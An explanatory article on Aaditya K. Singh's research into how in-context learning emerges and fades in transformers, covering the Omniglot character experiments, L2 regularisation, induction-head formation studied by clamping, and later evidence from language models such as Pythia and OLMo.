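# Aaditya K. Singh on the emergence and transience of in-context learning

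## Singh's research question and the 2022 result it started from

Aaditya K. Singh is a machine-learning researcher who studies in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt. The model does this without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People rely on this ability when they show a chatbot a few samples of what they want. In his papers, Singh investigates why the ability appears during training, even though ordinary language-model training is not designed to produce it, and whether it lasts if training continues.

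Singh studied computer science and neuroscience at MIT and in 2021 began a doctorate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. The supervisors were Andrew Saxe and Google DeepMind's Felix Hill, who died in December 2024. Singh's CV lists an internship in Hill's group from June 2021 to April 2022 and another at Meta in the second half of 2023, which included work on the Llama 3 language models. On a personal web page from the doctoral years, Singh describes an interest in "building and better understanding safe AIs" that can assist with science. In the thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (August 2025), Singh writes more cautiously about safety, hoping that knowing how abilities emerge or disappear during training will help the field of AI safety with larger systems. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning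 and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) still lists Singh at the Gatsby Unit.

### Two ways for a transformer to know an answer

The experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (in a language model, words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible answer. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a higher probability means a lower loss. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. Training repeats one step many times, adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

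The network keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer in turn adds its output to the list, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head scores each earlier position by comparing it with the current one, then copies information from the high-scoring positions into the current position's stream. A layer can have several heads working in parallel, and it adds their outputs together.

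Such a network can reach a correct answer in two ways. In-weights learning (IWL) relies on associations stored in the weights over many training examples, such as the one that lets the network complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In-context learning (ICL) uses information in the input to solve a task, without changing the weights. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, with "bar" after each positive one and "foo" after each negative one. A model that then labels a new positive review "bar" must have taken that convention from the prompt, since ordinary English doesn't link "bar" with praise.

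Before large language models, designers forced networks to learn from their input by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence. Memorising labels was then useless, because only the current sequence could supply the answer. But in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt even though it had been trained only to predict the next token of text. The question behind Singh's whole thesis is why ICL emerges when the training data do not explicitly require it.

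### The character task

The answer is hard to find using internet text, because nobody controls what is in it and the models are expensive to train. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a small substitute whose data they could control. Stephanie Chan of DeepMind led the work. Singh, then an intern there, helped with the ideas, the choice of experiments and the writing.

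The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence begins with a context of eight pairs, each an image of a character (the exemplar) followed by its label (a number). The sequence ends with another image, the query, which the model must label. The loss depends only on that answer. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, unlike in the older designs that forced in-context learning.

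For example, the character X might always have the label 23 and Y the label 24. In what the team called a bursty sequence, the query's class appears in three of the eight context examples. A second character also appears three times, so that the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. The first row of the table shows such a sequence. When the query is X, a model can find an earlier X and copy its label, or it can ignore the context and produce 23 from its weights. Both methods give the right answer, so success in training does not show which one the model used.

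| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (bursty) | X 23, Y 24, P 61, X 23, Y 24, X 23, R 7, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 |
| ICL evaluator | X 1, Y 0, Y 0, X 1, X 1, Y 0, X 1, Y 0 | X | 1 (correct) | 23 (wrong) |
| IWL evaluator | Eight other characters with their usual labels | X | Nothing to copy | 23 (correct) |

The other two rows are the evaluators, test sequences that distinguish the strategies. For the ICL evaluator, the experimenters randomly relabel two characters as 0 and 1 in each sequence and show each character four times, so the stored label 23 no longer helps. They score only the outputs 0 and 1, which means a random guess is right half the time. A model whose top answer is still 23 can pass if it ranks the correct one of 0 and 1 above the other. Chan and colleagues usually ran this test on characters they had kept out of training,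 for which the model had no stored label. Scores on familiar characters were only slightly higher.

The IWL evaluator leaves X out of the context, so the model has no match to copy from and can get the correct answer only from its weights. Because the model chooses among all the training labels, chance accuracy is about 1 in 1,600.

Chan and colleagues speak of a model's "bias" towards one strategy. The word fits because neither answer is wrong in itself when X is labelled 1 in the context but the model learned the label 23 in training. The relabelled sequence shows which source the model uses. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) kept this task and both evaluators in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

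### Which data favour in-context learning

The 2022 team suspected that certain statistical properties of language push a model towards ICL. Words come in bursts, so a rare surname may appear often in one novel and hardly ever in others. Most words are rare, and many change meaning with context. With the character task, the team could add these properties one at a time and run both evaluators on the result. The standard model had 12 layers.

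As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, ICL improved and IWL declined. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 classes took both trends further, though this comparison is slightly less reliable because some characters look the same after a flip. The effect of adding classes arises partly because the model sees each one less often and has less opportunity to memorise it. But when Chan and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of exposures per class, the model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to store the labels. Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary for ICL to emerge.

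The team was surprised to find that the more the images of a class varied, the more the model tended to rely on its context, even though the task had become harder. In the easiest condition, every image of a character was identical. In others, the experimenters added random noise to the pixels or used all 20 people's drawings. Variation hampered storing labels more than matching one image with another in the same sequence. Giving each character several possible labels, only one of which applied throughout a given sequence, also favoured ICL.

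In all these experiments the two strategies traded off, and no model was strong at both. Large language models have both, so something was missing from the data. Every character had been equally common until Chan and colleagues drew characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the character with frequency rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. When α is 0, all characters are equally common, and larger values concentrate the data on a few of them. At α = 0, the model showed ICL but no IWL. At α = 3, the three most common characters made up 97 per cent of the data and the model showed no ICL. At α = 1, the model retained strong ICL and could also label the ten most common characters from its weights.

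This compromise is plausible because, with 12,800 classes and an exponent of 1, the top ten characters account for roughly 29 per cent of draws, enough for the model to memorise them. The remaining draws are spread over thousands of characters that appear too rarely for it to memorise, so it has to use the context for those. Accuracy on these rarer characters stayed at chance on the IWL evaluator whatever the exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may differ in another training regime.

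Data alone was not enough to produce ICL. The team also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. They matched these networks to the transformer in size and depth and searched widely for good training settings, but none scored above chance on the ICL evaluator. The transformer also did better on IWL, so the recurrent networks' failure at ICL was not just a result of their capacity being used for memorising.

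It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because the task uses images instead of words and has one answer per sequence, and the networks are tiny. But the networks succeeded on characters that were absent from training, which shows that ICL can be real learning from the input. This counts against a general account that some researchers had argued for at the time, in which language models merely draw on examples from their training. Later work supports the pattern. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects of the data in a minimal network with little besides attention. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan (2025), a different Chan from the 2022 paper's lead author, reports similar in-context and in-weights behaviour in a full language model after fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

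### The induction circuit

None of this shows what the network does internally when it copies a label from its context. The best candidate mechanism came from the AI company Anthropic, two months before the character experiments appeared. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a mechanism that completes the pattern "A B … A" with B, whatever A and B are. For example, once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, the mechanism makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

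The mechanism, an induction circuit, uses two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about A, the token just before B, into B's residual stream. That stream then contains both "this is B" and, in effect, "A came before". The second, an induction head, is in a later layer. When A appears again, this head attends to the position whose stream contains "A came before", which is B's position, and copies B to the output. In the character task, A is X and B is 23.

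A single layer cannot do this. An attention head scores an earlier position using only the information stored there and at the current position, and B's position holds no information about A until another head writes it there. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the architecture so that a head could take the preceding token into account when scoring a position, which removed the need for another head to write that information first. One-layer models, which had hardly any ICL before, then developed it, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had without the change.

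Olsson and colleagues measured ICL differently from the character task, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The larger the drop, the more the model gains from the extra context. Early in training the drop was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose abruptly to around 0.4, which means that the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as it did early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and a visible bump appeared in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a phase change. Singh's 2024 paper examines how the two heads come to fit together so suddenly.

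The evidence that induction heads cause ICL is much stronger for small models than for large ones. When the Anthropic team switched off induction heads in small models made only of attention layers, nearly all the ICL disappeared. They did not run that experiment on their full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and ICL appear together. A causal link in large models is somewhat more plausible because individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated text and also matched words across English, French and German.

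After the phase change, the ICL score in these models stayed flat for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues cautioned that much could still be changing inside a model while the score was flat. Singh and colleagues point out that most work of the period nevertheless assumed that ICL, once it had emerged, would persist as long as the loss kept falling. This mattered to developers, who were increasingly training small models on far more data than the usual recipes called for, to get capable models that are cheap to run. The one hint to the contrary in the 2022 character experiments was that ICL rose early and then weakened in some runs. But those runs included many sequences with no match in the context, which copying cannot solve, so a drift towards stored labels was to be expected. In the runs with the highest burstiness, ICL showed no sign of fading by step 500,000, when the team stopped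 training.

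## 2023: in-context learning that appears and then fades

Singh and Stephanie Chan, who share first authorship of the 2023 paper, trained networks for longer. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, a hundred times as many as in 2022, though the team stopped some early once the outcome was clear. Their standard network again had 12 layers, with 64 numbers per position in the residual stream, and it learned from 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying a label from the context always gave the right answer. The team ran each experiment with two seeds (random starting values for the weights).

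With the longer training, accuracy on the ICL evaluator rose to a peak and then slowly fell until the ability disappeared. The peak came after step 500,000, so the 2022 team had seen only the rise. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose slowly. Singh and colleagues call this pattern transience.

Memorised sequences are not the explanation, because the network is almost never trained on the same sequence twice. The characters, their drawings and their order can all vary, which gives about 1.87 × 10^27 possible training sequences. With 32 sequences per step, a full run covers 1.6 billion of them (the paper gives 640 million, apparently an arithmetic slip), which is less than one in a billion billion. The individual characters do recur, however. Each one is the query about a million times over a full run, always with the same label, so the network has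 plenty of opportunity to store the labels.

The strategy that replaced ICL was only partly IWL. The network got every training sequence right, yet its accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose very slowly. The team suspected that the evaluator was responsible, because the correct label is always in the context during training and never in that evaluator. They built a variant that puts the correct label in the context next to the wrong character. This pairing can't help a network that copies labels by matching characters, but accuracy was higher with it and started rising sooner. The networks were evidently using the labels in the context to narrow down a stored answer. Singh's later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), identifies this hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), as the strategy that replaces ICL.

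Another variant swaps two familiar labels, so that X appears with Y's label, 24, and Y with X's, 23. A network answers 24 for X if it uses the context and 23 if it uses the label stored in its weights. This is harder than the standard ICL evaluator, where the stored label is not an available answer. With 1,600 characters, the networks never followed the swapped labels more than half the time. With 12,800, they did for a while, then followed them less often while the standard evaluator still showed no decline. The team tried these variants only in shorter runs, on images that a separate, frozen network had already encoded. Even so, the result suggests that ICL can look more robust than it is when a test leaves out the competing answer.

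### What delays the decline

The team found no consistent relation between the number of layers and the height or timing of ICL's peak, and the 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one. ICL declined at a similar rate at every depth.

The data mattered more. Going from 10 to 15 to 20 drawings per character raised the peak, as the 2022 results would suggest, but made the fall steeper. Adding characters raised the peak and also slowed the fall. To compare the two directly, the team split a fixed total of 256,000 image–label pairs in two ways. A network with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each retained ICL much better than one with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each, so that much variation within a class hurt ICL. Singh and colleagues suggest that having more characters helps for the same reason as in 2022, which is that each character comes up less often.

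The same reasoning led them to try uneven frequencies, using the Zipfian distributions from the 2022 work. With an exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later than with equal frequencies and then declined gently. The network also stored more labels, so stopping training at the right moment gave a model that could both learn in context and recall stored labels. With an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared. The three most common characters then make up more than four fifths of the data, and stored labels are enough for nearly everything. In these experiments, a moderate skew like that of natural language therefore delayed the loss of ICL but did not prevent it.

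To get closer to language, the team replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a language model's input. They took these from the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class held the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and "Espagne". ICL peaked lower than with images, and it emerged and faded in fewer steps. It faded in all eight datasets (two groupings for each model size), although with one seed it never emerged. The inputs were still lists of labelled items, not sentences, so this only partly closes the gap to real language models.

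### Regularisation and the contrast with grokking

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions do the task equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights. As Singh and colleagues increased λ, the decline in ICL became gentler and then vanished, at least for as long as they trained. They infer that the ICL solution needs smaller weights than the IWL one. This is plausible, since a single copying rule serves every character while memorising requires a separate association for each.

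The remedy made IWL transient instead, and the networks ended up with little or none of it. The training loss also levelled off at a higher value. When λ was above 0.0001, the penalty was too strong, and ICL faded again while IWL never developed.

The team tried regularisation because of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a rule that also works on new ones, a switch that regularisation may help cause. Transience looks like grokking in reverse, because the network starts with the more general skill and ends with a narrower one.

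Before a network groks, though, it fails on held-out examples, so an ordinary test is enough to tell that it has only memorised. In the character task, by contrast, a network that relies on stored labels still gets new sequences right if they contain familiar characters with their usual labels. Its weakness appears only when the labels change or the characters are new.

### Evidence that the two strategies compete

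The network lost in-context learning (ICL) even though ICL alone could solve every training sequence. To explain this, Singh and colleagues proposed that ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for limited room in the residual stream. If so, a wider network, which has more numbers per position, should keep ICL for longer. In wider networks, ICL did peak higher and decline more slowly.

The team noted that wider networks might simply be better at ICL, even when nothing competes with it. To check, they trained networks of different widths on sequences that only ICL could solve, and others on sequences that only IWL could solve. Width consistently improved IWL but not ICL, so the advantage of wide networks on the mixed task is hard to attribute to better ICL ability. If anything, their better IWL should have made ICL fade sooner.

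The team also applied the penalty on large weights to one part of the network at a time. Penalising only the attention layers left ICL transient, but penalising the image encoder or the MLP layers eased the decline. MLP layers process each position separately, and earlier research had linked them to stored facts. Making labels harder to store therefore helped ICL persist. Both experiments fit the idea of competition, but neither shows which components the strategies compete for, and the team present the evidence as preliminary. Competition also does not explain why IWL wins. The team guessed that attention never matches items perfectly, so copying always leaves a little loss that stored labels can remove.

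### The warning about overtraining

Singh and colleagues warned that small models trained on unusually large amounts of data ("overtrained") might gradually lose ICL without their developers noticing, because the loss would keep improving. They recommended testing ICL throughout training and, in some cases, stopping before the computing budget runs out. Their only other remedy, regularisation, sacrificed IWL, whereas early stopping left a network with both abilities. They suggested that nobody had yet seen ICL fade in large language models because text has a huge number of "classes" and a Zipfian skew, both of which postpone the effect.

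Other small-scale work has reproduced the effect. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP to label points on a sphere by the nearest of five hidden reference points. When training used only two sets of reference points, the network went straight to memorising. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL rose and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was much more persistent. This matches the earlier finding about the number of classes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports transience in a one-layer network that never forms induction heads, so the effect does not depend on that circuit.

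ICL does not always fade. Bryan Chan and his co-workers found cases in which it persisted, or existed alongside IWL, even though the two could do equally well. These exceptions matter for the warning because knowing that a model was trained for a long time on a task with two solutions is not enough to predict which one will remain.

### Evidence from language models

The loss of in-context learning seen so far in language models is narrower than the one Singh and colleagues feared. The most direct evidence comes from *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), which studied Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. Anand and colleagues gave the model syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with letters of the alphabet in place of X, Y and Z. They compared the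 probability the model assigned to the right answer, Z, with the probability it assigned to Y.

On ordinary letters, the model improved to near-perfect accuracy. When Anand and colleagues replaced X with a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell below chance, which means the model favoured Y, the word that had followed "All X are" in the first premise. The model had lost the ability to reason through an unfamiliar token, but not necessarily the ability to copy, since simple copying would produce Y.

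Anand and colleagues call the lost ability structural ICL, meaning ICL that works on any token, even one whose embedding is random. Conditional ICL only has to work on tokens with trained embeddings. In their small networks, training gradually sorted the embeddings of known words into clusters, far from the random embeddings of unseen words. Later layers probably come to depend on these clusters. If so, the loss would mainly affect tokens that hardly occur in the training data, including the "glitch tokens" that make some chatbots respond bizarrely.

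They also found signs of a broader shift in MultiBERTs, language models that fill in missing words. They trained a simple classifier to predict a word's part of speech from the model's internal activations, then tested it on scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog". As training of the language model went on, the classifier increasingly labeled "happy" as an adjective, even though it was in a noun's position. Context also added less information as training continued, and this decline came sooner for common words than for rare ones. These findings are closer to the 2023 result, though a classifier's output is weaker evidence than the model's own answers.

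L2 regularisation did not stop structural ICL from fading. Anand and colleagues had more success with making the network forget its embeddings. Resetting all of them every 1,000 steps or so preserved structural ICL but prevented the network from memorising anything in them. Resetting them only early in training allowed structural ICL and memorisation to coexist. The team used a milder version on GPT-2 large, which was already trained, temporarily giving random embeddings to about a tenth of the tokens during 2,000 steps of further training. Accuracy on syllogisms with unseen tokens rose from 2 to 93 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary ones barely changed.

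ICL on familiar tokens shows little sign of a general decline. Anand and colleagues' version of the character task lost structural ICL but kept conditional ICL. They had made some labels ambiguous, which gives the context an advantage it lacked in Singh's design and may explain the difference. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights on repeating patterns of random tokens. The ability to continue these patterns appeared around step 1,000 and was still nearly perfect when training ended at step 143,000. Rare tokens remained harder than common ones, but the gap narrowed early and then held steady. The models kept getting better at translating single words from examples until late in training.

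Singh's later work with Confavreux suggests the same. They and their colleagues gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a hidden line they fell on. With up to 200 examples per label in the prompt, the model learned to classify new pairs about as accurately as it did after fine-tuning on the same examples. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models also learned the task from context, though some did so less well.

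With in-context learning (ICL), the model tended to rely on habits such as checking which number was larger. If the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it continued the pattern and ignored the numbers. Fine-tuning made the model more confident and grouped its internal representations into two clusters, one per label, whereas ICL kept more detail about each input.

This is compatible with the Pythia result because the numbers and labels were all tokens with trained embeddings. Heavy training can destroy ICL on unseen tokens and leave it intact on familiar ones. Confavreux and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their results do not rule out that ICL was stronger earlier in training.

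Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, followed models through training. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, for example one for "big" and another for "many", then show three of the four combinations and ask for the missing one. A model can apply the definitions or copy the most similar example, which gives a wrong answer. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, got better at using the prompt as training went on. The word being asked about began to outweigh the similar example somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion, and the model could write the full word unaided only at about 3.6 trillion.

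Eleven of the 16 training series that Yang and colleagues examined never reached their accuracy criterion. In a few others, the influence of the copied example came back for a time. The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't solve this task with stored answers. That makes the task a good test of whether ICL survives while a model memorises other things, but a poor test of what happens when either ICL or memorisation would work.

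There is some evidence of competition in language models too. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) separated recognising a task the model already knows from learning a new one through examples, and found that these abilities compete during pretraining. Bryan Chan's team reduced ICL in Google's Gemini Nano 1 by fine-tuning it to memorise certain data. This shows that memorising can displace ICL in a real language model, but fine-tuning on selected data is very different from ordinary pretraining.

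Models can also become more reliant on their context during training. Singh and colleagues had left open how the length of the context affects this reliance. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers trained models on synthetic tasks with increasing numbers of worked examples in each context. On string and bit operations, longer contexts made the models increasingly dependent on the examples, and they failed to store the underlying rule. On a modular arithmetic task, length made no difference. The researchers think that models come to depend on the context when using it is easier than learning the rule.

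Overtraining may also make a model harder for developers to adapt later. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared checkpoints of three open models after further training on instructions or images, and found this effect.

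## 2024: how induction heads form during training

The 2023 experiments showed that ICL can fade, but not what changes inside the network when it does. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) next studied how the induction circuit forms, hoping this would later help explain the fading. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, they trained very small networks on a task that only ICL can solve. They concluded that the circuit probably appears suddenly because it has three parts that are of little use without one another.

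The networks have two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Every training sequence shows two characters with their labels and then a query that matches one of them, such as "X 3, Y 1, X". There are 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five possible labels. The team assigned labels at random in every sequence, as in the older designs that forced in-context learning. This removed the competition with in-weights learning that complicated the 2023 experiments. A standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which made it practical to try many variations.

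Early in training, the loss falls to 0.69 and stays there for a while. The network divides its probability about equally between the two labels in the context, so it is right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels. The loss then drops to almost zero in a phase change, and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent. Over the same period, second-layer heads begin to attend more to the correct label than to the other. The network also does well on characters it has never seen and on pairs of labels that never appeared together in training, so it has learned a general copying rule.

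### Several heads do the same job

All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree, and the first to form ended up the strongest. Switching it off in the trained network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and switching off any other single head had almost no effect. Judging by this test alone, none of the heads matters much.

The team then did the reverse, leaving only one second-layer head on at a time. The strongest head reached 98 per cent, and a weaker one reached 75 per cent. The heads' contributions add up, so the seven weaker heads together can make up for the loss of the strongest. Singh and colleagues therefore caution against relying only on knock-out ablations, in which researchers switch off one component and look for damage. A component that performs a function can seem irrelevant in such a test because other components compensate for its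 loss.

The first layer has similar redundancy. Three of its heads are previous-token heads. Each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and an induction head can draw on more than one of them. When the team removed these three heads but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. Removing the other five first-layer heads in the same way cut accuracy to 34 per cent, which indicates that those five help supply the label information the second layer copies.

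The network can learn the task with only one of these heads. The team trained it with a single second-layer head switched on throughout, and repeated this for each of the eight. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, but the phase change came later than in the full network, so the extra heads speed up learning.

The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network, which is consistent with the heads racing to reduce the loss. But the other heads did not form in order of how fast they learned alone. The team found mixed evidence that later heads specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Two weaker heads were very good at copying the labels that the strongest head most often got wrong. However, on the sequences that the strongest head got wrong, the other heads tended to do worse than usual, so those sequences may just be harder.

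In language models, the heads that do the copying can also change during training, even when the ability itself is stable. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active weights each. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2 per cent of training, but only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both. In one model, the two strongest early heads later lost the induction pattern completely. Xu also found that some heads still contributed to copying after they no longer looked like induction heads, so measuring attention patterns may miss some of the heads involved.

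### Why the change is sudden

To find out what makes the phase change so abrupt, Singh's team developed a method they call clamping. They hold chosen activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) at set values throughout training, while the rest of the network learns as usual. Clamping was inspired by optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that makes selected neurons respond to light so that researchers can switch them on and off.

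Researchers more often save checkpoints from an ordinary training run and measure each component in them. This shows when a component develops, but not whether its development affects the rest of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a similar limit of ablation. Switching off an induction head in a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

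A small mathematical model illustrates why intervening during training can reveal more. It has three vectors (lists of numbers), a, b and c, which stand for three parts of a circuit. Training adjusts them towards a solution built from the true values a\*, b\* and c\*, by minimising

L(a, b, c) = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)².

The loss depends on the product of the three, so improving one of them achieves little while the others are close to zero.

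A simplified example, which does not come from the paper, uses single numbers for a, b and c. If every true value is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The size of the gradient on a, which sets how fast training changes a, is (1 − abc) × bc. When a, b and c are all 0.1, the gradient is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1 while a stays at 0.1, the gradient is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so a learns about ninety times as fast.

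Without clamping, the three numbers grow together, slowly at first. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 takes more than half the time they need to reach 0.9, and lowers the loss only from 0.499 to 0.492. As each number grows, it strengthens the gradients on the other two, so growth speeds up. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only about a seventh of the total time and cuts the loss from 0.38 to 0.04. The loss therefore shows a long plateau followed by a steep drop, even though the update rule never changes. With b and c clamped at 1, the gap between a and its true value shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time, so the loss has no plateau and falls exponentially, fastest at the start.

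The plateau comes from a saddle point, a place where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Singh and colleagues prove that the toy model has one where all three vectors are zero. A small step of size ε in a favourable direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With only two vectors, the drop would be proportional to ε², which is larger when ε is small, so the third vector makes the plateau harder to leave.

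Measurements at checkpoints would be misleading in this toy model. During ordinary training, a hardly grows until b and c do, so a itself seems to go through a phase change. Only clamping b and c reveals that a is easy to learn on its own.

### The three subcircuits

The team applied the same idea to the real network, focusing on its strongest induction head. They split the induction circuit into five computations, which the table shows for the sequence "X 3, Y 1, X".

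| Computation | What happens in the example | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | From the position of label 3, a first-layer head attends to X | Previous-token |
| Previous-token copying | That head writes "X came before" into the label's residual stream | Previous-token |
| Routing | The induction head reads the right kind of information from each stream | Matching and label copying |
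| Matching | From the final X, the induction head attends to the position that contains "X came before" | Matching |
| Label copying | The induction head copies 3 to the output | Label copying |

Routing is necessary because the induction head has to use two pieces of information from the same stream in different ways: "X came before" to find the right position, and "this is 3" to produce the answer. Routing therefore belongs partly to matching and partly to label copying.

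The team clamped activations because clamping weights gave inconsistent results. They had tried giving a new network the first layer of a trained one. Learning was much faster when the two networks had started from the same random weights. Networks with different starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so the new network's second layer had to learn which directions to read from.

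They began by giving one first-layer head perfect previous-token attention from the start of training. Researchers often use this attention pattern to track the formation of induction heads, but fixing it made little difference, and the phase change remained. They then clamped the whole previous-token subcircuit. This shortened the phase change from 200,000 iterations to about 75,000 but did not eliminate it, because some second-layer components were still interacting.

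When the team clamped everything needed to find the right label, so the network only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially. When they clamped label copying instead, the loss still plateaued briefly and then dropped quickly. The plateau and drop nearly vanished when they also clamped the previous-token subcircuit, which left only matching to learn. This resembles the toy model, in which the phase change disappears when only one part is left to learn.

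Researchers had already suspected that previous-token heads and matching interact in this way. The finding about label copying was new, since many had assumed that copying was easy. Checkpoints alone would not have distinguished its role so clearly. When the team supplied perfect matching to each checkpoint of an ordinary run, label copying also seemed to develop in a phase change. The evidence for the previous-token subcircuit is less direct, because the team did not train it with both of the others clamped. Their first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier by separating information that normally shares a stream. The main result held across five sets of starting weights.

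In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a comparable task. They proved that, if all weights start at zero, training can change the network in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, only three of these mattered by the end of training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching label, and one sends that label to the output. These correspond closely to Singh's three subcircuits. Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve as training the full network, with slightly faster learning.

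### How the data change the timing

The subcircuits also help explain why some datasets delay the phase change. Adding more characters or more labels delayed it. To find out why, Singh and colleagues used clamping to train matching and label copying separately. More characters slowed matching but not copying, probably because the network has to tell more items apart. More labels made copying much harder but didn't affect matching. When the team trained matching and copying together, both changes caused a delay, and the difference between their effects was no longer visible.

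From this, the team suggested that a larger vocabulary might make copying harder for language models to learn and delay induction heads, because tokens act as the labels when a language model copies. Developers often prefer a large vocabulary because the same text then takes fewer tokens, so more of it fits in the context. The team did not test the suggestion. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is far larger than a set of five labels, and language models have many more layers, as well as MLP layers, which these networks lack. The team worked at a small scale partly because of limited computing power and partly to study one circuit in depth.

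Clamping would also be harder to apply to a language model, since it requires retraining. The team estimate that each iteration takes about three times as much compute as measuring a checkpoint. They hope clamped networks will learn fast enough to offset this, as those in the small experiments did.

### Tests in language models

Later researchers have studied the timing in models trained on ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, trained two-layer language models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per weight update) and context lengths. They found that

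tokens seen when induction heads form ≈ T × √(batch size × context length),

where T is a constant. If the batch is four times as large, induction heads form after half as many updates but twice as many tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.98. A later version, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, adds that the timing does not depend on the size of the model.

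In this formula, a longer context means fewer updates before induction heads form. Muşat and colleagues found the opposite in their simplified task, where the time needed grows with the square of the context length. The difference probably comes from the data. In their task, a longer context adds more wrong items to choose from, but the network still learns from only one answer per sequence. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more predictions per update and more repeated phrases.

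Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurs within the context and how reliably the same token follows it. If either value was too low, induction heads did not form. Near the threshold, a Zipfian distribution of token frequencies helped them form. Bursty sequences were similarly necessary for ICL in the 2022 character experiments, but Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads themselves.

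Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found evidence against the idea that the sudden change comes from a special batch of data arriving at the right moment. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, then retrained the models with the most influential samples removed or repeated. Removing these samples, up to a tenth of the total, slowed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples made almost no difference. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless repeated strings.

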